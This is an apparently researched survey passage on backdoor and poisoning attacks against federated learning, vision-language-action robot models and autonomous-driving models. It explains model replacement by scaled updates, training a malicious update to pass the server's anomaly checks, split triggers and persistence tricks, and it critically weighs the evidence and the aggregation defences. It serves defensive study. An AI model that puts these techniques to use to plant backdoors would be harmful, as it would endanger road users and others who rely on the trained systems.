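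A red patch used as the trigger cut a simulated walker's score from 961 to 42 and a simulated cheetah's from 861 to 1. The same patch hardly affected controllers built on clean world models. When the patch appeared only in the middle of an arm-reaching task, the arm did what the attacker intended until the patch disappeared and then completed its task, though a car might not get the chance to recover. The attack was noticeable in at least one case, because a four-legged robot's normal score fell from 697 to 519. Moderate fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the backdoor, and enough fine-tuning to remove it also badly damaged normal control. Riaño and colleagues did not test physical triggers or driving.

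*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on three vision-language-action models for robot arms. With 4% of the training demonstrations poisoned, backdoors that only had to make the robot fail succeeded in nearly 100% of simulated trials. The researchers acknowledge that the backdoors may not have caused all of those failures, because these models also fail without an attack. Making the arm carry out a sequence of actions chosen by the attacker was harder and worked 58.4% of the time on average. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* attributes this difficulty to the need to control many successive actions.

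That 58.4% success rate came from a trigger that combined an object in view with a phrase added to the instruction. The phrase alone worked 66.7% of the time and the object alone 46.2%. Text was also the stronger trigger in the graffiti study, so success rates for combined triggers are a poor guide to how well a roadside object would work alone.

The same attacks were less successful on a real arm. A backdoor that made the arm release its gripper worked in 20% of trials, compared with 94% for a visual trigger on the same model in simulation. One that made the arm perform a sequence chosen by the attacker worked in 50%. The arm completed only 60% of its ordinary tasks, so it may not have been capable of much more.

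*TrustVLA* (2026) proposes a defence that looks for a compact trigger in the camera image and alters the image before the robot acts on it. The defence does not guarantee recovery when the trigger is inseparable from the objects the robot has to deal with. The yellow rider is such a trigger, because removing it would also remove the person the car must avoid.

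## How a malicious update installs a backdoor in federated learning

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that an attacker who runs one client could install a backdoor with a single update, even though that client holds only a small slice of the training data.

### How averaging dilutes a poisoned client

Write $G^{t}$ for the shared model in round $t$ and $L_i^{t+1}$ for the local model that client $i$ trains from it. If $m$ of the $n$ clients take part, the server computes

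$$G^{t+1}=G^{t}+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(L_i^{t+1}-G^{t}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the server's step size. If $\eta=n/m$, the new shared model is simply the average of the $m$ local models.

Suppose ten equally weighted clients train the logistic stop-sign classifier from earlier, in which a trigger weight $v$ of −8 was enough for a working backdoor. One malicious client trains $v$ from 0 to −8, while the nine honest clients leave it at 0. The average is −0.8, so a triggered sign still scores $4-0.8=3.2$ and the shared model gives "stop" a probability of 96%.

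Dilution slows the attack but doesn't necessarily stop it. If the malicious client takes part in every round and brings its own $v$ back to −8 each time, the shared $v$ after $k$ rounds is

$$v_k=-8\,(1-0.9^{k})$$

The backdoor then has an even chance of working after seven rounds, and the probability of "stop" falls to 5% after twenty. But in a deep network, training by honest clients also changes the weights that the backdoor uses, so the backdoor can weaken between rounds. A server that picks ten of 100 clients at random each round will also select any one client only about once in ten rounds.

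Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured attack success rates on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. After one round of ordinary poisoning by one client, the attack success rate averaged 1.7% across eight trigger shapes. When the client took part in all 200 rounds, the average was 85.9%.

Some servers weight each update by the number of training images the client reports. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses equal weights because a malicious client could exaggerate that number. If nine honest clients have 1,000 images each and the attacker claims 9,000, the attacker's update gets half the total weight.

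### Replacing the shared model

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker doesn't wait for small contributions to add up. The attacker trains a complete backdoored model $X$ on clean and poisoned images, then works out which local model would turn the next shared model into $X$. Setting $G^{t+1}=X$ in the averaging formula and solving for the attacker's submission $\tilde L$ gives

$$\tilde L-G^{t}=\frac{n}{\eta}\,(X-G^{t})-\sum_{\text{honest}}\big(L_i^{t+1}-G^{t}\big)$$

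The attacker can't see the honest updates in the last term and leaves it out. The new shared model is then

$$G^{t+1}=X+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{\text{honest}}\big(L_i^{t+1}-G^{t}\big)$$

Close to convergence, the honest clients' updates mostly reflect quirks of their own data and nearly cancel out, so the shared model becomes almost exactly $X$. This attack is called model replacement.

With ten equally weighted clients, $n/\eta$ is 10. The table applies this factor to the trigger's weight. In the last row, the server shrinks any update larger than a typical honest one (norm clipping). The example assumes that the poisoned update was of typical size before the attacker scaled it.

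| The attacker's update | Submitted change in $v$ | Change in the shared $v$ | Probability of "stop" with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | −8 | −0.8 | 96% |
| Scaled by 10 | −80 | −8 | 2% |
| Scaled by 10, then shrunk to the honest size | −8 | −0.8 | 96% |

The limit holds the attacker to a one-tenth contribution per round, but the backdoor can still build up if the server keeps selecting the same client.

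The timing of a malicious update also affects how long the backdoor lasts. Early in training, the honest clients are all learning the same basic shapes, so their updates point in similar directions and overwrite part of the backdoor. In experiments on text, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors inserted in very early rounds soon disappeared, while later ones tended to last.

### The first image results

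In image experiments, Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker tried to make the shared model classify certain cars as birds. The triggers were features already in the photographs: green paint, racing stripes, or a wall with vertical stripes behind the car. Only the attacker's clients had training images with these features. Each client's update had a weight of one hundredth, so the attacker scaled the malicious update by 100.

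One malicious update raised the attack success rate to almost 100%, with no loss of accuracy on other images. The success rate then declined gradually. Ordinary poisoning in a single round failed to install the backdoor. Attackers who could take part repeatedly did as well controlling 1% of the clients with model replacement as they did controlling 20% with ordinary poisoning.

These success rates come from only three held-out photographs per feature, which the researchers randomly rotated and cropped to make 1,000 test images. The experiment shows that the update survived averaging, but it is weak evidence of how well the backdoor would recognise green cars in general. Model replacement also worked with a pixel pattern that could be added to any image, while ordinary poisoning scored 10%, no better than a model without a backdoor.

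Nguyen and colleagues confirmed the effect of scaling. With the same factor of 100, one update raised the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 1.7% to 99.8%.

They also had eight independent attackers strike one after another, ten rounds apart, each with a different trigger and target class. Each backdoor worked almost perfectly at first but had nearly disappeared by the time the next attacker struck. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the shared model ended with a clean accuracy of 0.5%. The last attacker's success rate was 99.3%, and the other attackers' rates were zero. A model that outputs the last attacker's class for almost every image would get these scores, so the repeated scaling had probably wrecked the model rather than given it a backdoor.

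Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants cars to interpret a certain advertisement as a stop sign. A backdoor uses the advertisement itself as the trigger, so the attacker need not alter any billboards, whereas adversarial examples would require altering hundreds.

### Why the backdoor fades

Once the attacker leaves, honest clients keep training the shared model, which can weaken the backdoor much as fine-tuning on clean images does. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one. They suspected that green cars were closer to the honest clients' images, so honest updates were more likely to overwrite what the model had learned about them.

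*Attack of the Tails* (2020) introduced edge-case backdoors, whose triggers are natural inputs so rare that they are unlikely to appear in anyone's training or test data. One example, which later researchers reused, is a photograph of a Southwest Airlines plane labeled "truck". On a road, the equivalent might be an unusual farm vehicle. As with any rare trigger, few correctly labeled images counteract the false labels. The paper also proves that a model robust to backdoors in general would have to be robust to adversarial examples, which nobody knew how to guarantee.

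*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) targets weights that change little during training, rather than rare inputs. A small share of the weights typically accounts for most of the change in each round. The attacker sees which weights changed most in the previous round, assumes that honest clients will change the same ones again, and trains the backdoor using only the others. This makes later honest updates less likely to overwrite the backdoor.

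They measured durability as a backdoor's lifespan,

$$l=\max\{\,t:\ \text{attack success rate after } t \text{ rounds} > 50\%\,\}$$

counting rounds from the attacker's departure. On a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. The Neurotoxin backdoor stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. Across ten text and image tasks, the researchers report that the method can double the durability of earlier backdoors.

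The image tasks are weaker evidence for triggered backdoors because none of them added a trigger to the images. The attacker either mislabelled 512 images of one ordinary class or used rare images such as the Southwest planes. Dao and colleagues also note that *Neurotoxin* used the same data to train the backdoor and to test it. Its image results may therefore show how long a model retains particular false labels rather than how long it responds to a trigger in new scenes.

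Even a short-lived backdoor can reach cars. If a carmaker runs one round a night, 67 rounds take more than two months. A car that receives the model during that time keeps the backdoor until its next update, even if the server's newer version no longer contains it.

### Splitting the trigger

An attacker who controls several clients can split the trigger among them instead of giving them all the same poisoned images. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie and colleagues published in 2020, each client trains on one piece of the trigger, such as one of four small bars, and the attacker later shows the model the whole pattern. The attack was meant to exploit the server's averaging, which combines the clients' smaller, less noticeable changes. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) repeated the conclusion that DBA was more successful and stealthier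 than attacks with a single trigger.

*Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) extended the method to make the backdoor last longer. Its attack, FCBA, gives each corrupted client a different combination of trigger pieces, using every combination except the empty one and the complete trigger. With $k$ pieces, the attack needs $2^{k}-2$ corrupted clients, which is 14 for four pieces and 510 for nine. A federation of 100 companies or vehicles is therefore too small for the nine-piece version.

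Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *SADBA*, removed this requirement by sampling the combinations and sharing them among whatever clients the attacker has. Their attack also positions the trigger in each image to bring the image closer to the target class, and adjusts the malicious clients' training so that none falls far behind the others. They report that carrying out the attack requires at least one client, compared with 14 for FCBA with four pieces, though success may require more. On small pictures of clothing, with four pieces, SADBA's success rate was 49% after 50 rounds without further poisoning, compared with 31% for FCBA.

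The attack was noticeable in the published CIFAR-10 plots, where clean accuracy stays below 50% for all 50 rounds after the poisoning. An operator who knew what accuracy to expect would probably reject the model or restore an earlier version. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that SADBA adapts less well when clients' data differ greatly.

### The same rules for every attack

These studies used different numbers of attackers, schedules and datasets, so their success rates aren't comparable. *BackFed*, a benchmark by Dao and colleagues, runs the attacks under common conditions. Each attack controlled 10% of the clients, and the server chose participants at random. The attackers had 300 rounds to poison a model that had already converged, and honest training then continued for another 300 rounds. Each malicious client had its own data.

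The table covers attacks on plain averaging with no defence. FEMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters, divided among clients by writer. A3FL and IBA both compute the trigger from the current shared model. A3FL optimises a small patch, while IBA trains a network that generates the trigger. The success rate is the average over the last 30 rounds of poisoning.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: success (%) | CIFAR-10: lifespan (rounds) | FEMNIST: success (%) | FEMNIST: lifespan (rounds) |
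|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fixed trigger | 58.2 | 263 | 65.2 | 48 |
| Split trigger (DBA) | 37.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Edge-case images | 46.6 | 0 | 91.6 | 198 |
| A3FL | 96.9 | 299 | 60.1 | 40 |
| IBA | 100.0 | 299 | 97.6 | 299 |

DBA did worse than the whole trigger on both datasets, although the complete patterns had the same number of pixels. Dao and colleagues attribute this to random selection of attackers, under which one piece of the trigger may reach the server several rounds after another. The original experiments brought all the attackers into the same rounds. When Dao and colleagues restored that schedule, DBA became more successful and lasted longer.

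Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, found a second problem with the original claim. The usual comparison set one attacker using the whole trigger against four attackers using a piece each, so it changed both the number of attackers and whether the trigger was split. They tested the two changes separately in 875 federated training runs. Adding attackers who all used the whole trigger raised the success rate in every run, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally. In a setting like the original one, a single attacker who struck four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers.

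Splitting the trigger helps in some layouts. Placing the pieces in the four corners of the image worked better than using the whole trigger on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs, but DBA's compact arrangement did not help. The corners of an image file are easy to edit, but they don't correspond to fixed places on a road. As a car approaches, an object in one corner of the camera image soon moves elsewhere in the image or out of it.

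In models trained on the pieces, a single piece of the trigger could also activate the backdoor. The best piece reached a median of 86% of the whole trigger's success rate, compared with 19% for models trained on the whole trigger. This makes accidental activation in traffic more likely, because anything that resembles one piece might set off the backdoor.

Edge-case backdoors outlasted the fixed trigger in only one of *BackFed*'s two image tests. On FEMNIST they lasted 198 rounds, four times as long as the fixed trigger. Their lifespan on CIFAR-10 was zero, but this is weak evidence that they fade quickly, because the attack's success rate never exceeded 50.5% and there was little success to lose.

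Neurotoxin worked better when all the malicious clients trained on the same images. With different images, each client picked a different set of rarely changed weights, and together these sets included more of the weights that honest clients do change. An attacker who controls several clients can copy images between them, but independent attackers would not share data.

Model replacement performed best. Scaled updates in a single round achieved a 99.4% success rate on CIFAR-10, again with plain averaging and no limit on update size.

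The server's step size also affects how long each of these backdoors lasts. Dao and colleagues found that larger steps install a backdoor faster but also make it fade faster once the attack ends. The difference between the fixed trigger's 263 rounds in *BackFed* and the ordinary backdoor's 11 in *Neurotoxin* therefore reflects the training systems as well as the tasks. Twelve of the nineteen studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed reported no test in which only honest clients continued training.

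*BackFed* also found mistakes in published code. Most implementations added the trigger after rescaling the pixel values, although a real trigger is in the image before that step. The official A3FL code allowed pixel values that no image could contain, and correcting this made the attack much less effective.

### Triggers that resemble the target

In the most durable attacks in these tests, the attacker chooses a trigger to suit the model. *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach further. It trains the model to represent images with the trigger much as it represents real examples of the target class, instead of linking the trigger directly to an output. If the target is "speed limit", the model's internal representation of a stop sign with the trigger becomes similar to that of a real speed limit sign, before the final layer assigns a class. Honest clients keep training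 the model to recognise real speed limit signs, so their updates help preserve the features that the backdoor uses.

Zhu and colleagues gave the attacker control of one of 100 clients, which the server selected about ten times during the attack. The table shows attack success rates at the end of that period, with no defence.

| Dataset | Ordinary poisoning (%) | Neurotoxin (%) | A3FL (%) | SPA (%) |
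|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.0 | 63.8 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.3 | 74.7 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 98.7 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

Neurotoxin was no better than ordinary poisoning on CIFAR-10 or the traffic signs. In the last row, which matters more for driving, one client that took part about ten times installed an almost perfect traffic-sign backdoor without any special method. This fits the logistic example, in which seven contributions were enough if honest training did not change the trigger's weight. But the traffic-sign images are small pictures of single signs, with the trigger edited in. The Off-Track Attack targets a federated driving model.

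In a persistence test with three malicious clients, Zhu and colleagues found that SPA's success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack ended. A3FL's backdoor lasted about as long, while those from the other methods, including Neurotoxin, faded quickly.

Some of that persistence may not come from the poisoning. SPA's trigger is a noise pattern that the attacker computes to push the current shared model towards the target class, which is also how an attacker makes an adversarial example. In *BackFed*'s tests of this kind of attack, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was already as high as 60% before the poisoning began. Honest training can't remove the part of the trigger's effect that doesn't depend on a backdoor. When Zhu and colleagues left out the step that computes the trigger, SPA's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.9% to 68.1%, about the same as ordinary poisoning.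 An attacker who has to use a real roadside object as the trigger may have a success rate closer to 68.1%.

The colour of an ordinary object used as a trigger can matter. In *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) trained a model to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Two of the ten clients were malicious, and the trigger was a black or white face mask or pair of sunglasses, added to the photographs with image-editing software. In the table, the matching colour is white when the attacker wants the model to output "blond" and black when the attacker wants "black".

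| Trigger and intended error | Matching colour (%) | Other colour (%) | Matching colour, defended server (%) | Other colour, defended server (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, black hair as blond | 91.7 | 84.7 | 86.1 | 71.8 |
| Sunglasses, black hair as blond | 94.1 | 87.9 | 96.9 | 90.1 |
| Mask, blond hair as black | 99.9 | 91.3 | 99.8 | 95.5 |
| Sunglasses, blond hair as black | 96.6 | 93.0 | 97.7 | 94.9 |

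The matching colour had a higher success rate in all eight comparisons, usually by 3 to 9 points. The largest gap, 14 points in the first row, is unreliable because the black mask's success rate varied enormously between runs. The attack was stronger in the two defended columns, so they don't show how much the defence helped.

Herath and colleagues conclude that a defence tested with one colour may seem more effective than it is. The same could apply to a sticker on a road sign, though they did not test one. Some of the difference may not come from the backdoor, since a white mask might also make an unpoisoned model predict fair hair slightly more often.

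### Cover from uneven data

A server that rejected every update that differs from the rest would also reject honest ones, because driving conditions vary a great deal between fleets. A fleet in northern Sweden trains on snow and long nights, and one in Seville on glare and dry roads. Federated learning exists partly to combine such data, so the server has to accept updates that look unusual. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) concludes that uneven client data increases the risk from poisoning and weakens aggregation rules meant to resist it.

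In the ten-client example, if all honest updates are about the same size, the server can set the limit at that size, and the attacker contributes one-tenth of an ordinary update. If some honest updates are three times the typical size and the server wants to keep them intact, it has to raise the limit to that size. The attacker can then scale its update by three and contribute three-tenths of an ordinary update.

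An attacker who knows how the server checks updates can also train the malicious model to pass. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this by minimising

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anomaly}}$$

The first term of the attacker's loss rewards accuracy on both clean and triggered images. The second penalises whatever the server treats as abnormal, such as a large distance from the current shared model. When honest clients' updates vary more, the attacker can stay within their range while giving up less of the backdoor.

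Uneven data across clients can also help a backdoor persist. If only one client has many pictures of level crossings, few updates from honest clients will correct what that client teaches the model about them.

Uneven data across clients can also hinder the attacker. Honest updates may be less likely to cancel out, which makes model replacement less exact, and a malicious client may have few images of the class it wants to target. Unevenness was a difficulty for SADBA but hardly affected SPA, whose success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed above 99% whether the data was fairly uneven or almost even.

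Secure aggregation prevents the server from comparing clients' updates. In a simplified version, one client adds a secret random number to a weight in its update and another subtracts the same number, so the two cancel in the sum. This protects privacy, because a raw update can reveal something about the images the client trained on, but it also hides a change ten times larger than the others. The server might notice an unusually large sum, but it could not tell which client caused it or remove only that client's part.

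## Federated driving models under attack

Malicious updates threaten cars only if carmakers or their suppliers use federated learning. At least one supplier uses it in production with data centres as the clients, whereas most attack studies treat each client as a car.

### Who trains this way

NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* gives the most detailed account of production use. The company reports that its federated platform has been in production for over a year. About 30 data scientists use it, and it has trained a dozen released models, including a detector for traffic lights and signs and a model that identifies the car's path.

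The platform uses federated learning partly for legal reasons. China, the EU and other jurisdictions limit the export of driving data, and one global model needs fewer approvals than a separate model for each country. The platform has only two clients, which take turns, so the server receives changes from one client at a time and doesn't average them.

Projects that use cars as clients are less advanced. Solooki writes in *From Pilot to Production*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, that most federated learning in transport is still at the pilot stage and rarely reaches production across a fleet. Solooki's employer helps customers move from pilots to production, so it has an interest in this view. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) names Toyota and Ford as companies exploring the method. Research projects include AI Sweden's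 *Continuous, active Federated Learning for data streams* and HABES's *A Federated Perception Architecture for Robust Safety-Relevant Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In the second, ten simulated cars jointly adapted YOLOv8 detectors, without any attack.

Other companies still collect their driving data in one place. WardsAuto reports that Hyundai is building a data centre for the recordings it expects from its cars. Bosch and CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, trained their joint system on data from fleets of up to 1,500 vehicles (Mobility Global, 2026). For such companies, poisoned recordings are a more immediate risk than malicious updates.

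### The Off-Track Attack

Garg and colleagues' Off-Track Attack plants a triggered backdoor in a model that takes a single camera image and predicts 17 points along the car's path. The images come from the Zenseact Open Dataset, which vehicles collected while driving in 14 European countries, and the annotations come from the route the vehicle actually drove.

Forty clients, each representing a vehicle, train the model over 30 rounds. In each round the server picks ten clients at random and averages their updates. Each client trains on 60 new images per round, because a real car may have to discard old ones. Four of the forty clients are malicious and add a red square to 30% of their images, moving the last five annotated points so that the path ends in a right turn.

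The number of malicious clients in a round follows the hypergeometric distribution, which *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) also uses for randomly selected attackers. The chance of at least one is

$$1-\binom{36}{10}\Big/\binom{40}{10}\approx 0.70$$

Malicious clients therefore take part in about 21 of the 30 rounds. On average, one of the ten clients selected each round is malicious, so about 3% of the images used in training are poisoned. With this many opportunities, the attackers don't need model replacement.

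Garg and colleagues measured the prediction error as

$$E=\frac{1}{17}\sum_{i=1}^{17}\lVert p_i-\hat p_i\rVert_1$$

where $p_i$ is a point on the true path, $\hat p_i$ is the predicted point, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the errors in the three coordinates. They computed it on test images with and without the red square, always against the true path. The table gives averages over five runs, with a last column from separate runs in which all clients were honest.

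| Defence | Error without trigger | Error with trigger | Difference | Error without trigger, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 3.52 | 0.33 | 3.11 |
| LFR | 2.92 | 3.31 | 0.39 | 3.06 |
| Loss Defence | 2.99 | 3.18 | 0.19 | 3.03 |
| PCA Defence | 3.27 | 3.48 | 0.21 | 3.26 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.24 | 3.30 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| FLTrust | 3.01 | 3.40 | 0.39 | 3.04 |
| LossFusion | 3.08 | 3.28 | 0.20 | 2.99 |

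The paper gives the LFR difference as 0.33, but the two scores differ by 0.39. LFR, Loss Defence and LossFusion reject updates that raise the error on the server's own images. The other three defences compare updates with one another or with an update the server computes.

Garg and colleagues conclude that none of the defences effectively countered the attack, although they also call Loss Defence and LossFusion effective. Multi-Krum reduced the difference much further than either, but they count it as a failure because its predicted paths still followed the trigger on visual inspection. They don't say how many paths they inspected or how many of them turned.

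The small differences don't refute the claim. If the trigger moved only the last five points, averaging over all 17 would shrink the effect by a factor of 3.4. The 0.33 without a defence would then be 1.1 per altered point, apparently in metres, and Multi-Krum's 0.06 would be 0.2. The error can also stay the same when the trigger shifts a point. If the model normally puts a point 1 m to the left of the true path and the trigger moves it 2 m to the right, it is still 1 m off. Measuring the distance between the predictions with and without the trigger for the same scene would have avoided this problem.

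The table doesn't prove the claim either, because Garg and colleagues don't report the error on triggered images for an unattacked model. A red square might disturb that model's predictions too, and if it raised the error by 0.2, that would account for the whole difference between images with and without the trigger under four of the defences. Garg and colleagues also don't report how much the five runs varied. Multi-Krum's error on images without the trigger was 0.22 lower with the attack than without it, which suggests sizeable variation between training runs. This variation makes rankings of the defences unreliable, but it has less effect on the difference between errors with and without the trigger, because both errors come from the same models.

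It is also unclear how dangerous the turn would be. If the distances are in metres, the last five points lie 95 to 155 m ahead, and a car at 50 km/h would take almost seven seconds to reach the first of them. The model would predict many new paths in that time. To steer the car off the road, the trigger would have to stay in view or also affect the nearer points.

The researchers tried a more realistic trigger in one photograph of a person on a road holding up a computer screen that shows the pattern. A model trained with LossFusion predicted a path to the right. When they edited the person out for comparison, the predicted path looked reasonable. But the edit removed both the trigger and a pedestrian whom a driving model might steer around. The same person with a blank screen would have been a better control.

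### Steering, traffic lights and rough roads

Kumar, Ebbrecht and colleagues, in *SecFedDrive* (2024), also tested a backdoor triggered by a small coloured patch in a model that predicts the steering angle from a camera image. The attack success rate on an undefended model was 93.6% with one malicious client out of ten and 99.7% with five. It was about 2% on their own system, which checks images before training and searches the model for triggers.

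However, a steering angle is a continuous value, and Kumar and colleagues don't say how close the output had to be to the attacker's angle to count as a success. Their real-road images were also only 32 pixels square. With the example camera used earlier, a 20 cm sticker 10 m away spans 20 pixels of a 1,280-pixel-wide image, but it would span half a pixel if the image were shrunk to 32 pixels wide. The result is therefore weak evidence about roadside objects. The image check has another weakness if it runs on the clients, because a malicious client could skip it.

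Mia and Amini (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, trained a traffic-light classifier with 20 clients, five of them malicious. They compared 14 aggregation rules under seven poisoning attacks. Most of the attacks degrade the model generally, but the scaling attack plants a trigger and enlarges the malicious updates. The paper reports only overall accuracy, not how often the trigger worked. Under plain averaging, the scaling attack cut accuracy from 99.7% to 51.3%, low enough that a customer would reject the model. Several other rules kept accuracy above 99%, but this doesn't show that they stopped the backdoor, because a successful backdoor would also leave overall accuracy high.

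*FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) covers attacks on a camera model that classifies road surfaces, in which malicious vehicles relabel uneven roads as smooth. The attack has no trigger and affects uneven roads in general, so a developer with correctly labelled pictures of them could notice the fault. Liu and Papadimitratos consider it more practical than a backdoor because the attacker changes only labels. Their defence filters suspicious updates, excludes vehicles that repeatedly send them and then removes those vehicles' earlier contributions from the model. On average, it beat the best rival defence by 9.49% in recognising the mislabelled class and by 4.47% on attack success. Those gains may not carry over to triggered backdoors.

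### How many clients can an attacker control?

The attacker controls 10% of the clients in Garg and colleagues' study and 25% in Mia and Amini's. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that such shares are unrealistic in large systems. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so a 25% share would be about 250 million phones. Devices cost about $25 each to buy. Hijacking other people's phones requires evading malware detection and keeping the malicious code compatible with a changing app. A team that could do this could make money more directly through bank fraud.

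"Back to the Drawing Board" puts the realistic limit on compromised clients at 0.1% for an attacker who can only alter local data, and 0.01% for one who controls the device and its updates. In a simulation with 1,000 clients, data poisoning by one client (0.1%) lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1% when the server simply averaged the updates. Limiting the size of updates kept the loss below one percentage point at realistic shares of compromised clients. Part of the protection comes from selecting clients at random for each round, since most rounds include no malicious client.

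These experiments tested only untargeted poisoning, which, unlike a backdoor, has to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues note in an appendix that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. Their results are therefore good evidence that a few malicious clients can't easily wreck a large shared model, but much weaker evidence that those clients can't plant a backdoor.

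Cao and Gong (2022) replied in *MPAF* that an attacker doesn't have to hijack real devices, because one computer can run many fake clients with free phone emulators. In one test, adding fake clients equal to 10% of the genuine ones lowered accuracy by 32%, even though the server discarded extreme values. Cao and Gong also objected to relying on average risk, because a malicious client might be selected near the end of training, when honest clients have little time to undo the damage.

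Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that operators already keep fake accounts out. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) argue that fake clients are plausible on poorly protected platforms, while well-protected services face at most a small share of hijacked devices. Between these extremes, an attacker could hijack a few devices and use their data to make many fake clients more convincing. Cars probably belong near the well-protected end if each one must prove its identity with a key stored in its hardware. This check would stop an emulator from posing as a car, but it would not stop malware inside a genuine one.

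*XFED* (2026) argues that an attacker could use malware to compromise a significant share of genuine clients, and cites real infections as evidence. Thousands of cars may run the same software, so one flaw could expose many of them at once. *XFED*'s attack doesn't require the compromised clients to communicate with one another, but it is untargeted, as are the attacks in *Fake or Compromised?* and *MPAF*.

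The evidence on backdoors is mixed. *DOPA* (2025) reports success rates of 70–100% in most scenarios with a single malicious client. But *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that idealised tests often overstate the risk. When backdoor and untargeted attacks were retested under more practical conditions, several became less effective or visibly damaged normal performance, and results varied more between datasets.

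One reason is that many studies guarantee the attacker a place in every round. Suppose the server picks ten of 100 clients at random. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round. They also note that a given client has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being picked five rounds in a row. Consecutive selection matters less for a backdoor that can build up over separate rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that training continues after the model converges, so a malicious client can wait to be selected again.

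Companies have apparently not treated poisoning as urgent. Of the nine industry platforms that Chen and colleagues list, only IBM's and Alibaba's offer an aggregation rule designed to resist it.

### Thousands of cars or a few companies

The earlier logistic example shows how much the size of the federation matters. As before, whenever the server selects a malicious client, that client trains the trigger's weight to −8, and the honest clients don't change the weight. The federations in the first and last columns below are invented.

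| | Fleet of cars | Garg and colleagues' federation | Group of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 10,000 | 40 | 5 |
| Selected per round | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Malicious clients | 1 (0.01%) | 4 (10%) | 1 (20%) |
| Rounds with a malicious client | 1% | 70% | 100% |
| Rounds until the trigger works half the time | About 6,900 | About 7 | 4 |

At one round a night, the single car would need almost 19 years to implant the backdoor by ordinary poisoning, and honest training would probably erase it long before then. But if the server accepts updates of any size, the car can use model replacement, which requires it to be selected only once. That would take about 100 nights on average. A large fleet is therefore a good defence only if the server limits the size of updates and the attacker controls very few cars. If malware infected 100 of the 10,000 cars, about 70 rounds of ordinary poisoning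 would be enough.

Garg and colleagues' federation fits neither kind of real system well. A fleet of 40 cars would be tiny, and it would be surprising if four out of 40 companies conspired to attack the model.

In a group of five companies, one malicious member is 20% of the federation and takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this threat impractical because the members have signed contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. An outsider would have to break into a company and stay undetected. These are real obstacles, but an employee with access to the training system wouldn't have to break in. Shejwalkar and colleagues did test companies whose users supply bad data and found no effect, but again tested only untargeted attacks.

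NVIDIA's two clients take turns training the model instead of averaging their updates, so a malicious change isn't diluted. If the compromised client trains last, the finished model contains its backdoor at full strength. If the honest client trains last, the effect is like fine-tuning on clean data, which a backdoor can survive.

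## Defences at the aggregation server

The defences that Garg and colleagues compared on driving data all act when the server combines client updates into the next shared model. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts such defences into those that look for outliers among the updates, those that limit the influence of every update, and those that repair the combined model afterwards. Each method relies on an assumption about how honest and malicious updates differ, and an attacker who can break that assumption evades the defence.

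### Rules for combining updates

Krum assumes that honest updates lie close together. Suppose $n$ clients send updates $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and the server allows for up to $f$ malicious ones, with $2f+2<n$. For each update, Krum adds up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, the set $N_i$:

$$s_i=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2$$

Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to the updates closest to it, and the server uses only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead. Trimmed mean treats each weight separately, dropping the largest and smallest submitted values and averaging the rest.

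Norm clipping, which shrinks every update longer than a limit $c$ to that length, doesn't try to identify anyone. Many servers also add a small random number to each weight, written $\varepsilon$ below, to blur whatever remains of a backdoor:

$$G^{t+1}=G^{t}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{c}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\Big)+\varepsilon$$

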